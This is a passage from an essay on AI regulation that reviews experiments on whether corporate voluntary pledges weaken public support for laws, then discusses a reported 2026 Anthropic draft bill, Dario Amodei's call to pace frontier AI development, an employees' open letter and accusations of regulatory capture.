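Most of the drop came from getting everyone to join, even when their actions were weak. The percentages changed so much partly because they count wins. If support for a ban fell from 51% to 49% in every contest, its supporters would go from winning all of them to winning none, although only one person in 50 had changed sides. The simulations therefore show the effect on power rather than the size of the change in opinion.

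Later research found much smaller effects. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) reports two experiments with over 2,800 participants, using real corporate campaigns. In one, Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste had no significant effect on support for a law on returning bottles. In the other, reading about Walmart's efforts to reduce the use of insecticides that harm bees raised support for regulation by about three points out of 100.

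They also repeated the part of the earlier study in which a whole industry acts, where the loss of support had been greatest. They found no effect across the full sample. Among participants who passed a check on whether they had taken in the information, support for regulation fell by less than two points. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) found that an announced change in company practice can increase support for a law, depending on people's politics.

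The Walmart experiment suggests why the total effect is so small. People who read about the company's efforts were more likely to think the problem was already being solved, a belief associated with less support for regulation. But they also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose a law, which was associated with more support. In the Coca-Cola experiment, the pledges made the company seem more moral and credible, but didn't make it any better at persuading people to support or oppose the bottle law.

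This is reassuring about public opinion on AI, where demand for regulation is already high. In the seven-country conjoint study, people who trusted technology companies were no less likely than others to agree that AI needs regulation. But Kim and colleagues studied only the general public, and they say their results reveal little about companies that lobby regulators directly. Malhotra and colleagues also found the effect among officials, who write the laws.

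An industry-wide pledge would also be unusually easy to arrange in AI. Thousands of companies use plastic packaging, but only a handful of developers build the most capable models, so a few signatures could make voluntary action look complete. Malhotra suggests that outside bodies should audit voluntary programmes and tell the public what companies actually do. This would help people tell strong promises from weak ones, which participants in the experiments did poorly.

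The legitimacy of developers can therefore conflict with that of overseers. If the public trusts a developer, a regulator that blocks its model may look heavy-handed. If the public distrusts the developer, blocking the model will be popular, but the developer may get little credit for cooperating and may share less information with the regulator. This conflict is avoidable, because a company can gain trust by supporting a strong regulator, as long as people believe the regulator would be free to rule against it.

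### Anthropic's bill and the charge of regulatory capture

In the second half of 2026, AI companies and their employees asked the US government for more oversight, and several people objected to how they did it. On 28 July, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk.

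Anthropic was also privately circulating a bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

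These reported objections are about the bill's content. Someone could think that "imminent" is too strict a standard without knowing who drafted the bill or that it was confidential. But much of the disputed content concerned how the government would make later decisions. Requiring proof in court before an agency can act is the kind of procedural requirement that Bagley criticises, and it would be especially hard to meet when the developer holds most of the evidence. As with Boeing's delegates, someone has to make sure that unlicensed evaluators are competent and willing to report bad news.

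The secrecy may still have made things worse, because a company that publicly calls for restraint while privately circulating a weaker bill than the one under consideration gives people a reason to doubt its motives. Companies often send draft laws to legislators, and Congress could have held public hearings on this one later. But if Anthropic had published the draft itself, critics couldn't have suggested that it had something to hide, though they would probably have made the same complaints.

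Amodei openly published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. It also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

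Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. No regulator has yet adopted this plan, so the charge of capture is mainly about who wrote it and whom it would benefit. Leading companies do sometimes favour rules that smaller rivals can't afford, so the charge is worth checking. A waiting period for the strongest models would apply to Anthropic itself and might let others catch up. Expensive assessments could protect Anthropic if small companies also had to pay for them, but the plan is for frontier developers. Rival companies' support for the September call makes it less likely that a slowdown would serve only Anthropic, but the leading developers could still all have an interest in one.

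The November plan was criticised despite its openness, but comparing it with the October bill is not a fair test of whether openness helps, because the content and the critics differed as well as the procedure. Safety advocates had found the bill too weak, whereas Sacks was criticising a plan for more regulation and might have opposed it whoever had written it. An accusation about authorship can be a sincere concern about neutrality or a way to reject a policy without discussing its merits.

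The employees' letter has a better, though imperfect, claim to be disinterested, because its signatories were asking the government to help slow down their own industry, in which many of them probably own shares. They also know things that an overseer needs to know. The letter gave these employees a voice in the debate. But 1,100 insiders can't speak for the people who would live with the risks, any more than their employers can, so the letter doesn't show that the public had a voice too.

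Researchers could separate these objections by showing people different versions of a bill. Some would read that Anthropic had written it, and others that a congressional committee or a consumer group had. The versions could also vary in whether the bill came from private talks or public hearings, and in how strict it was. If support depended mostly on strictness, Anthropic could answer its critics by changing the text, but if it depended on the author, even a much better bill would have to come from someone else.
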